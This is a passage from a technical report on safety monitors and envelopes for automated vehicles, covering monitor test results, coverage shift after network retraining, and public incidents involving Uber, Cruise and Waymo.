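Results for whole runs matter more to passengers, because a vehicle responds to alarms throughout a drive. Cheng and colleagues report these results for the monitor as it was before the search. In the motorway test, the monitor at the 5% setting raised at least one alarm before each of the 25 collisions, but also in 42 of the 50 runs without a collision. At the junction, it raised at least one alarm before 98 of 99 collisions and in 26 of the 33 safe runs.

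Stricter settings helped only a little on the motorway. When the monitor had to detect danger at three moments in a row, it still raised alarms in 39 of the 50 safe runs. At the 1% setting, the number of safe runs with alarms fell to 30, but the monitor missed four of the 25 collisions. These runs packed several dangerous manoeuvres into about 20 seconds, so ordinary driving should produce fewer false alarms.

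The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision on the motorway and 2.8 seconds before it at the junction. The motorway median is longer than the three-second period the monitor was trained to recognise. Since the monitor also raised alarms in most of the safe runs, some of these early warnings were probably false alarms in runs that happened to end in a crash.

The monitor takes only 2.5 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor because it uses messages that the car's modules have already produced. It therefore depends on those modules, especially perception, since a version that used only perception messages performed almost as well on the motorway.

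### Do the results count against RSS?

On the motorway, neither fixed rule detected any dangerous moments. RSS raised alarms in three of the 25 runs that ended in a collision, but always more than three seconds before the collision. At the junction, time to collision raised an alarm in every run, safe or not. Its median warning came 1.1 seconds before the collision. The EU rule for cut-ins does not require a car closing at 60 km/h to avoid a collision with so little time left.

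These scores are weaker evidence against RSS as an envelope than they seem. The test measures whether an alarm predicts a crash within three seconds, but RSS guards against a worst case that may never happen. A car driving 20 m behind another at 20 m/s can break the RSS distance rule for minutes without crashing, and the test counts every such moment as a false positive. The monitors also only raised alarms, while an envelope would have made the car brake when it broke the rule, which might have prevented some of the collisions.

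However, RSS at the chosen threshold gave no alarm in 22 of the 25 motorway collisions, so an envelope with the same settings would not have intervened. Cheng and colleagues argue that rules like these suit particular conflicts, such as one car following another, but work poorly when several vehicles interact. They do not report the braking and response times they used for RSS, so it is unclear how much a more cautious setting would have helped.

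### What carries over to the road

When engineers derive a boundary from simulations, an error in the simulator becomes an error in the limit that the car applies. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s², but the real one brakes at only 3 m/s² on a wet road. Ignoring delays, the simulated car needs 1.6 m to eliminate a closing speed of 5 m/s, while the real one needs 4.2 m. A boundary derived from this simulator would allow a gap of 3 m, which is too short for the real car to avoid a collision.

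Cheng and colleagues reduced one source of error by running Apollo's perception on simulated sensor data, whereas many other studies give the driving system the true positions of objects. Their monitor therefore learned from perception mistakes, but mistakes on rendered images may differ from those on camera images taken in real rain.

The boundary also depends on the parameters the engineers chose. MLCSHE's experiment allowed the network to report at most two objects, each for one continuous period. The search therefore could not test a detection that flickers on and off several times, although this might well cause a late reaction to a cut-in. EvoEye's motorway parameters describe only the other vehicles, so the search could not show how the monitor performs in spray. A car that drives in conditions the parameters leave out needs a new search.

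A learned monitor also needs its own test evidence, but this may be easier to obtain than evidence for the driving network because the monitor is small and its inputs are simple. Positions and speeds have a clear meaning that pixels lack. Engineers could, for example, try to prove that the risk score never falls when the gap shrinks and everything else stays the same. Such a proof would not show that the monitor raises its alarm in time.

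A more cautious design would keep a fixed rule such as RSS and let the learned monitor only add interventions, never cancel one. An error in the monitor could then cause needless braking but could not weaken the fixed rule. Engineers could also use MLCSHE's search to test the rule, widening the margin wherever the search finds an unsafe region that the rule permits. The rule would still apply in any region the search missed, whereas a boundary learned only from the search might leave the car unprotected there.

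## Does the envelope still protect as well after the network improves?

In simulated driving, the share of crashes that a monitor prevents can fall as the network improves. This matters because engineers can leave an envelope unchanged for years while they keep retraining the network inside it. If the envelope kept preventing the same share of crashes, every safer network would make a safer car, and engineers would only have to retest the network. Zhao and colleagues suggested something similar, that a fixed subsystem might hold the failure rate roughly constant across software versions.

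### Multiplying two measurements

If the network alone crashes at rate r and the monitor prevents a share c of those crashes (its coverage), then

crash rate with the monitor = r × (1 − c)

The argument for a simple checker relied on measuring the network's crash rate and the monitor's coverage separately. Suppose the network alone would crash once in 10,000 hours and the coverage is 99%, so that the car crashes once in a million hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the car's rate directly takes three million hours without a crash. Demonstrating the network's rate takes only about 30,000 crash-free hours. If the monitor then prevents a crash in all 300 simulations where the network alone would have crashed, we can be 95% confident that the coverage is at least 99%.

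Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution "illusory" in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. The formula is correct for one network and its monitor. It goes wrong when engineers apply the coverage measured with one network to the next, because the crashes that remain after retraining may be the ones the monitor cannot prevent.

In the table's invented example, the monitor prevents 90% of crashes into a vehicle ahead, but none of the crashes in which the self-driving car steers into a vehicle beside it.

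| Crashes per million km | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Into a vehicle ahead, without the monitor | 90 | 10 |
| Into a vehicle alongside, without the monitor | 10 | 20 |
| Total without the monitor | 100 | 30 |
| Prevented by the monitor | 81 | 9 |
| Coverage | 81% | 30% |
| Total with the monitor | 19 | 21 |

The new network is 70% safer by itself, but the car with the envelope crashes slightly more often. With the old coverage of 81%, the formula would have predicted about six crashes instead of 21.

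If retraining had left the crashes into vehicles alongside at 10, coverage would still have fallen, to 45%, but the car would have had only 11 crashes. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) state the general rule that an improvement is certain to help the whole system only if it corrects some failures without causing any new ones. Retraining a network does not guarantee this. Popov and Strigini also point out that nobody can define a checker's coverage without specifying what it checks. Guerin and colleagues likewise define safety gain and residual hazard for a particular network and its monitor.

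Averaging can cause a similar error even when the network stays the same. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 cut-ins happen in dry weather and 1,000 in spray. In dry weather, the network alone would crash 9 times, and the monitor prevents 99% of those crashes. In spray, the network alone would crash 10 times, and the monitor prevents half. The monitor's average coverage over all cut-ins is 94%, and applying that figure to the network's 19 crashes leaves about one. About five would actually remain, because most of the network's crashes happen where the monitor is weak.

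Popov and Strigini express this error as a covariance. Let θ be the probability that the network fails in a given situation, C the coverage in that situation and C̄ the average of C over all situations. The failure rate is then

r(1 − C̄) − Cov(θ, C)

In the example, C is low where θ is high, so the covariance is negative and subtracting it raises the rate. Engineers can remove the error by averaging the coverage over the network's crashes instead of over all cut-ins, but a new network has different crashes, so they would need a new average.

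### Five versions of one driver

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator. They trained an end-to-end driving network by reinforcement learning and saved five versions during training, C1 to C5. The monitor used no machine learning. It tracked obstacles ahead with lidar, which the network did not use, and commanded emergency braking when the car came too close to an obstacle for its speed.

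Each version drove 150 routes through a simulated town at four levels of traffic, with four random seeds for each combination, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. The default level had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the harder levels doubled the vehicles, the pedestrians or both. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

The researchers first ran each scenario without the monitor and recorded every command. If the car crashed, they replayed the same commands with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the researchers could not have told whether the monitor would have detected it.

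The table shows crashes per kilometre at two of the four traffic levels.

| Version | Default: network alone | Default: coverage | Default: with monitor | Doubled vehicles: network alone | Doubled vehicles: coverage | Doubled vehicles: with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
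| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

At the default traffic level, C5 alone crashed 42% less often than C2 alone. With the monitor, C5 crashed slightly more often than C2, because the monitor cut C5's crash rate by 57% (from 0.29 to 0.125) and C2's by 76% (from 0.50 to 0.120). With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor and 18% more often with it.

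Averaged over the four levels, C5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. An engineer who assumed the same coverage as measured with C2 would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

The monitor still prevented between 54% and 76% of crashes for every version at every traffic level, but it helped C5 less than it helped C2.

### How far to trust the experiment

Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the number of runs allows a rough check. Each version drove 600 scenarios at each traffic level, and each run ended at the first crash, so there were at most 600 crashes per version at each level. With 600 crashes, the fall in coverage from 76% to 57% would be about seven standard errors, far more than chance would produce.

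The evidence that the whole car became less safe is weaker. The 95% interval for the 18% increase runs from a 4% decrease to a 45% increase, and it would be wider with fewer than 600 crashes. C5 with the monitor did worse than C2 at all four levels, by 13% on average, but the levels used the same routes, so they are not four independent tests.

The driver was also very immature. Even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 km at the default traffic level, and all five versions came from one training run with one monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how often it will. In their data, the safer of two networks usually also made the safer car. Comparing each pair of versions at four traffic levels gives 40 comparisons, and in 34 of them the order was the same with and without the monitor.

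Coverage can also be similar for different networks. Argus prevented about half of the collisions of each of its three driving networks. But these networks had similar crash rates without Argus, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when a network improves a lot.

The CARLA experiment unfairly favoured the monitor in one respect, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was already coming and so could not cause one. With C5 at the default level, the monitor raised false alarms at 0.6% of the simulation steps, which at ten steps a second is one every 17 seconds on average. In a real car, some of these false alarms would cause hard braking with another vehicle close behind. Terrosi and colleagues add that a better network might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that would trigger the monitor's emergency braking.

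### Fewer failures that are harder to detect

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall in detection, but a better overall result, in a simulation of a robot arm that has to put a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, assessed from a picture whether the arm had succeeded. The researchers kept this model fixed and trained the arm's controller on the simulator's assessments instead of the model's, so the training did not reward the controller for misleading the model.

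One common failure was a "hover", in which the arm holds the cube above the tray floor and does not let go. The researchers compared three controllers over 10,000 attempts each. The first and last rows of percentages are averages over 20 repetitions.

| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers | 1,592 | 1,764 | 175 |
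| Hovers the judge accepted as successes | 497 | 721 | 86 |
| Share of hovers the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |

Guan and colleagues call this change "coverage shift", meaning that a fixed monitor detects a smaller share of failures because the failures have changed. The tray's rim explains much of the shift, because it can hide the gap under the cube from the camera when the cube hovers below the rim. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. After training, 53% of the remaining hovers were below the rim, up from 31%.

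The middle column shows that an update can shift coverage without improving the controller. The researchers refitted the controller to all of its attempts, good and bad. Its success rate did not change, but the judge accepted a larger share of its hovers. This rise accounts for about half of the total increase, so the training method may matter as much as the improvement.

Accepted hovers nevertheless fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts, because hovers became nine times rarer while the share the judge missed grew only 1.6 times. The same comparison explains the CARLA result. From C2 to C5 at the default level, the share of crashes the monitor missed rose from 24% to 43%. The network's own crash rate had to fall by 44% to keep the monitored car's crash rate from rising, but it fell by only 42%.

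Reusing the old figure would have been misleading for the robot too. At the untrained controller's rate, the judge would have accepted about 55 of the 175 remaining hovers, but it accepted 86.

The experiment used a scripted controller with a few adjustable parameters, and the central result comes from one task, one judge and one camera position. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a neural controller might behave differently.

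### When the vehicle changes

Coverage shift affects monitors that miss some failures. Retraining the network cannot weaken an envelope that blocks every unsafe command, but the envelope's assumptions about the vehicle can also become outdated.

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested this on a simple simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal past ten round obstacles. A learned controller chose its acceleration and turning rate. A control barrier function, which the researchers call a shield, corrected any command that would bring the vehicle closer to an obstacle than its braking distance,

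mv²/(2F)

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. For a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s², this distance is 33 m. If the car becomes 20% heavier and the braking force stays the same, it can brake at only 5 m/s² and needs 40 m. A shield with the old mass would then intervene 7 m too late.

The researchers trained five controllers with the shield, then changed the vehicle's mass and its braking and acceleration forces without updating the shield. The vehicle collided with obstacles, mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. When they gave the shield the new values, the collisions disappeared at every setting they tested. With weak brakes, the corrected shield intervened more often and the vehicle did worse at its task. Retraining the controller made little difference in most cases.

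Stolz and colleagues propose linking the shield to the engineers' other models of the vehicle, so that a change in the mass or the brakes automatically updates the shield. This suits a planned redesign, where engineers know the new values. Brake wear is harder to handle, because somebody has to notice and measure it. In the experiment, the simulator supplied the exact values.

### A product that survives retraining

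Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a case in which engineers can legitimately multiply. It concerns a monitor so simple that they can plausibly claim it is perfect, meaning that it would never miss a failure it is supposed to detect. Instead of its coverage, they use the probability q that it is imperfect. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

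M + r × q

where r is the failure rate of the main system and M is the rate of failures that come from anything the two parts share, such as a sensor. The multiplication works because knowing that the monitor has a flaw somewhere does not change the chance that the main system will fail in the next hour. The formula also assumes the worst about a flawed monitor, namely that it misses every failure.

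Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and an assessor is 99% sure that the checker is perfect. Multiplying the network's rate by the remaining 1% doubt gives one undetected failure in 100,000 hours. If a shared sensor also causes one failure every 50,000 hours, the total is about one in 33,000 hours, and most of the risk comes from the sensor. After retraining the network, engineers have to measure r and M again, but they can keep q because it describes only the checker.

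This q is a degree of belief, so a fleet's actual crash rate may differ from the result. If the checker has a flaw, every car has it. It is also hard to claim that a checker is perfect when it has to detect other road users. The lidar monitor in CARLA missed crashes with every version of the driver, so its q is 1 and the formula includes no benefit from it. The method is better suited to a check such as a speed limiter, or to the part of an envelope that calculates a safe distance from measurements, with the errors in those measurements counted separately.

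### What each update has to repeat

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. This takes much more work than the shortcut, and the work grows as the network improves. To show that the monitor prevents 99% of the new network's crashes, engineers need about 300 cases where it prevents a crash the network would otherwise have caused. If the network alone would crash once in 10,000 hours, collecting those cases takes three million hours of simulated driving. If the next version is ten times safer, it takes 30 million hours.

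Searching for dangerous scenarios finds crashes much faster, but it changes the mix of crashes. Engineers have to weight the results by how often each scenario occurs on the road, as in importance sampling. Otherwise they will measure how well the monitor covers the crashes the search found, rather than those that would occur on the road. Injecting artificial faults into the network's outputs has the same problem. Popov and Strigini warn that a checker's success against injected faults may be unrelated to its success against real ones.

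Engineers can also compare the old and new cars by running both, with their monitors switched on, through the same scenarios. Any scenario that only the new car fails is a warning, even if the new network performs better on average. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of coverage, but it can reveal failures only in the scenarios tested.

Several methods reduce the number of simulations. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, studied updates to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping on seven vehicle models. Their 224 tests took 59 hours. Their method, CRISP, ranks the tests by how close each came to a violation before the update. If the car must keep a gap of 20 m, for example, a test where the gap shrank to 21 m runs before one where it never fell below 45 m. CRISP can also skip tests on vehicles that behave alike. Over five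 updates, it saved about 3.3 hours on average and found 78.8% of the failing tests.

CRISP works best when an update is small and the tests that were close to failing remain the most likely to fail. But a retrained network may fail tests that the old one passed by a wide margin because, as *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, the effects of a change in an autonomous system do not stay local.

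Engineers can also reuse what a search learned about the previous version. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, trained an algorithm to move a simulated pedestrian so that a car would hit them. The car had a blind spot that narrowed from 30° to 6° over ten versions. Continuing to train the old search on the new car often gave worse results than starting again. Their preferred method learns a new search from scratch and combines it with the earlier ones, giving more weight to whichever works best in the current situation. This could find failures with less training. With the monitor switched on, such a search would look for crashes that get past both the network and the monitor.

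*Bug2Scenario* (2026) creates a family of variations on each known failure. After an update, engineers can rerun the family to see whether the cause has disappeared or only become rarer. These tests cannot reveal a new kind of failure, so engineers also need to run a fresh search.

Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of failures that the monitor misses and the number of missed failures per attempt, with the counts behind each. They also recommend keeping a set of test cases that fall near the line between success and failure. For the cut-in, that set could include cars only partly in the lane or half hidden by spray. Engineers could then see whether the monitor handles these cases before a new network makes them a larger share of the remaining crashes.

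## What have incidents on public roads shown?

Some failures appear only in traffic, even after engineers have searched for scenarios and retested every update. Official records describe several of these failures in enough detail to ask what a scenario search needed to find, what a run-time monitor needed to detect and what a safety envelope needed to forbid. These events were recorded because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate a crash rate or how often a monitor or an envelope prevented harm.

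### Tempe, 2018: protection switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental ADS hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The test operator behind the wheel was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a timeline of the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

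| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
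| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, when the car was still about 107 m away. But whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions, which in her case showed that she was walking across the road. The software could have predicted the crossing from her movement only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

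Uber's software then suppressed braking for one second. It did this in any emergency, defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The delay allowed time to check that the hazard was real or for the operator to take over, but the software gave the operator no warning during it. Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision entirely. It could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

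The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Braking at a constant 7 m/s² from there would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Uber later removed the delay, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³ and let the software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of a collision. Braking like this slowed a Waymo in Santa Monica from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in January 2026, according to Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. That reduction in speed removes almost 90% of the car's kinetic energy.

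The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, with a separate radar and camera. This system was close to the independent checker that Koopman and Wagner had proposed two years earlier, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later, so the main advantage of Volvo's system was that it braked at once.

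Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed that night. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the situation on a closed track with a dummy and the same model of car. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Testers did not need an unusual search to find the basic scenario, a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and Uber trained them for it. But a simulation could have exposed this particular failure only if it ran the real perception software. A simulator that gives the driving system the true class of every object removes the changes in classification that led to the crash. MLCSHE's experiment would also have missed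 these changes, because each object kept a single label.

A monitor could have detected that the software had changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times while she moved steadily towards the car's lane. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away. It could have stopped in about 42 m, even with Uber's slow build-up of braking.

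To prevent the Tempe crash, an envelope would have had to forbid driving at 44 mph towards any solid object that could reach the lane before the car passed, however the software classified it. The crash is good evidence that a checker can work without recognising objects, since the sensors had tracked something solid for more than five seconds.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's design relied on her to act in the emergencies in which the software held back, although the NTSB found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

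When Uber resumed testing, it moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would have priority. Both systems could then run together, so the technical conflict that had led to one being switched off was solvable.

### San Francisco, 2023: a harmful fallback

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

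Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that after some collisions its cars might pull over when they should stay where they were. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

Pulling over is a common minimal risk manoeuvre, and it makes sense when another vehicle has hit the car from the side and left it blocking a lane. In this incident, however, the manoeuvre itself caused harm.

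Many simulation tests could not have revealed this. In Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, for example, each run ended when the car crashed, so it could not show what the car would do next. To find the problem, the tester would have had to continue the run after the impact and include a person under the car. Road testing was also unlikely to expose it. Cruise estimated that a similar event could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so a million miles of driving would have had at most about a 10% chance of including one.

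A monitor would have had to detect that a pedestrian directly in front of the car had disappeared from view at the moment of impact and had not reappeared. The matching envelope rule would keep the car stationary after contact with a person until somebody has checked around and under it. Cruise made a similar change, updating its software to keep the car stationary after more kinds of collision. But a stationary car may block an ambulance or remain in the path of fast traffic.

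### An update that changed how cars treated school buses

Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 concern a service already open to the public. A recall filing is useful evidence about testing because the maker has to describe a behaviour that its pre-release checks did not stop. The number of cars recalled is less informative. It reflects the size of the fleet because all the cars run the same software, so one incident can lead to a recall of thousands.

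| Recall | Vehicles | Events listed | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations | Slowed or stopped, then passed the bus | Software update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Detected water, slowed and drove on | Limits on where and in what weather cars drive |
| Closed freeway sections, June 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 | Entered construction zones | No freeway driving |

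US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 caused Waymo's cars to sometimes pass school buses without waiting. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users, so it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and sent the car past.

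Here an update to one function caused a failure in another. The feature for clearing the way had caused no such problem before, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. To catch this failure, a test would have had to continue until the bus withdrew its stop arm. The new software would have passed a test that ended as soon as the car stopped. Waymo did not state in the filing which school-bus tests it ran before the release.

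A monitor that predicts collisions might have raised no alarm, because the road ahead was often clear. Waymo says that no collisions resulted and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But a child can step out from behind the bus when the car is already too close to stop. In one case in Austin, Texas, a Waymo passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

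The envelope rule would have been to stay stopped while the bus's red lights flash or its stop arm is out. A following-distance rule such as RSS does not cover this case. Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as checking trajectories against traffic law, but the filing does not mention the layer. The public record therefore does not show whether the layer lacked this rule, failed to detect the signals or prioritized clearing the way. The updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for the bus, but Waymo does not say whether it changed the driving model or the validation layer.

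Waymo's fleet monitoring identified an event on 22 September that the company later recognised as the first case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) records that media reports prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November. In-service monitoring thus helped to limit how long the fault lasted, but the last car was updated eight weeks after the first event.

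### Why incidents continued after the fix

The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these may have involved cars that did not yet have the update. Every car had the update before another incident on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

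The best documented later case has a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car's software prompted a human remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

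The situation was unclear, so the car stopped and asked for help, as a good monitor should make it do, but the remote assistant gave a wrong answer. To prevent the violation, an envelope would have had to overrule the assistant and keep the car still for as long as its own sensors could not rule out an extended stop arm. A car with that rule might also wait indefinitely behind a bus parked for the day, which is the kind of problem remote assistance is supposed to solve. To find this failure, a scenario search would have had to include wrong answers from the assistant as well as the bus and the traffic.

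In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's school bus recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

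That majority does not by itself show that the update failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query began about 50 weeks later. Even if the weekly number of incidents had fallen by 80%, slightly more than half of the total would have come after the fix. But Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If the incidents also stopped then, those after the fix occurred within about four months, and their weekly number must have been at least roughly half the earlier level. The update would then have been a partial success at best.

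By mid-May 2026, Austin's public list of incidents contained two failures to stop for school buses that year, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026). The NTSB also mentions two in Austin that January. These figures are consistent with an improvement during the year, but they cover one city and depend on how incidents are discovered. The bus in the January case carried cameras that record passing vehicles, and a similar violation beside a bus without cameras might never be listed.

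### Water the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that the cars may slow but not stop when they detect such water on faster roads.

The software had detected the water, so a better perception monitor would have added little. It lacked a limit on the command, such as a rule against entering water of unknown depth. The filing gives no reason why the software slowed the car without stopping it. Its designers may have wanted to avoid stopping on a fast road, where a following driver might hit the car. If so, the envelope would also need a fallback, perhaps turning off the road before the water or stopping well short of it with warning lights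 on.

A scenario search could easily miss this failure even if its search space included floods. If the score is the smallest distance to another road user, an empty flooded road would count as perfectly safe. To find the failure, the tester would need a simulator that models how deep water affects a car and a score that accounts for loss of control.

The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have survived many releases and most of Waymo's driverless mileage, as the earlier calculation about rare events suggests. The filing again does not mention the validation layer, so it is unclear whether the layer approved the trajectory into the water or had no rule that applied.

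### Ramps that were closed

The third recall followed incidents in April and May 2026 in which Waymos drove onto closed sections of freeway. Motor1, citing the NHTSA recall, reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The software did not recognise the ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

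A construction zone is harder to describe in a search for test scenarios than a cut-in. Speeds and gaps are single numbers, but crews can close a ramp with many arrangements of signs, cones, barriers and parked trucks, some of which may be missing or knocked over. A search that varied only traffic would not produce any scenarios with closed ramps.

A monitor could compare the map with the camera's view of the road. If the map shows an open ramp but the camera shows a row of cones across it, the monitor could slow the car even if the software cannot interpret the scene. A safety envelope could forbid the car from crossing the cones. Neither would work if the car did not detect the cones or signs. The public reports do not include enough detail about the cause to establish which objects the sensors detected or how any onboard checker handled them.

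### Drawing the envelope around operations

Waymo did not yet have a permanent repair for the flooding or construction problems when it filed the recalls, so it restricted where and when its cars could drive. For floods, it changed the "approved scope of operation" on the day of the San Antonio incident, using weather controls and map changes to exclude faster roads when and where flooding was likely. To address the construction problem, it stopped all freeway driving.

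Both measures narrow the ODD. They work like an envelope, but they limit roads, weather and times instead of individual steering or braking commands. An onboard checker has to determine within a fraction of a second whether a trajectory leads into deep water. An operational limit can rule out that road an hour before the car would reach it, even if the software still could not respond correctly to the water. Waymo could also apply such a limit within hours, without retraining and retesting a network.

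The weakness of a weather limit is that someone has to predict accurately which roads will be hazardous. In May, after Waymo had introduced the flood restrictions, videos from Atlanta showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater. The Dallas Observer reported that Waymo then suspended service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. The restrictions had not excluded enough, but the public record does not show whether the forecast, the map or the rule was at fault.

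A wider restriction is safer but rules out more trips. Waymo's freeway restriction ruled out every freeway trip to keep cars out of a small number of closed sections. It also kept passengers out of high-speed cut-ins like the one in the running example, a hazard unrelated to the recall.

Uber made a similar change after Tempe. Before the crash, its software could operate only on mapped routes, but Uber left the weather limits to the operator and didn't restrict driving at night. It resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph. At a constant deceleration of 7 m/s², the lower speed shortens the braking distance from about 29 m to 9 m and gives detectors, monitors and fallbacks more time to work.

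The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. In an email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. The January incident happened at 7:55 on a school morning, so at least one Waymo was still driving during those hours. A pause would have prevented that violation, whether the cause was the prediction software or a remote assistant's mistake.

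Restrictions also limit what the maker can learn. While Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, the miles they drive provide no new evidence about how they handle closed ramps. If no further incidents occur during that period, that shows the restriction works, but Waymo needs separate evidence that the repaired software recognises a closure before it lifts the restriction.

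## What must makers show before release and keep checking afterwards?

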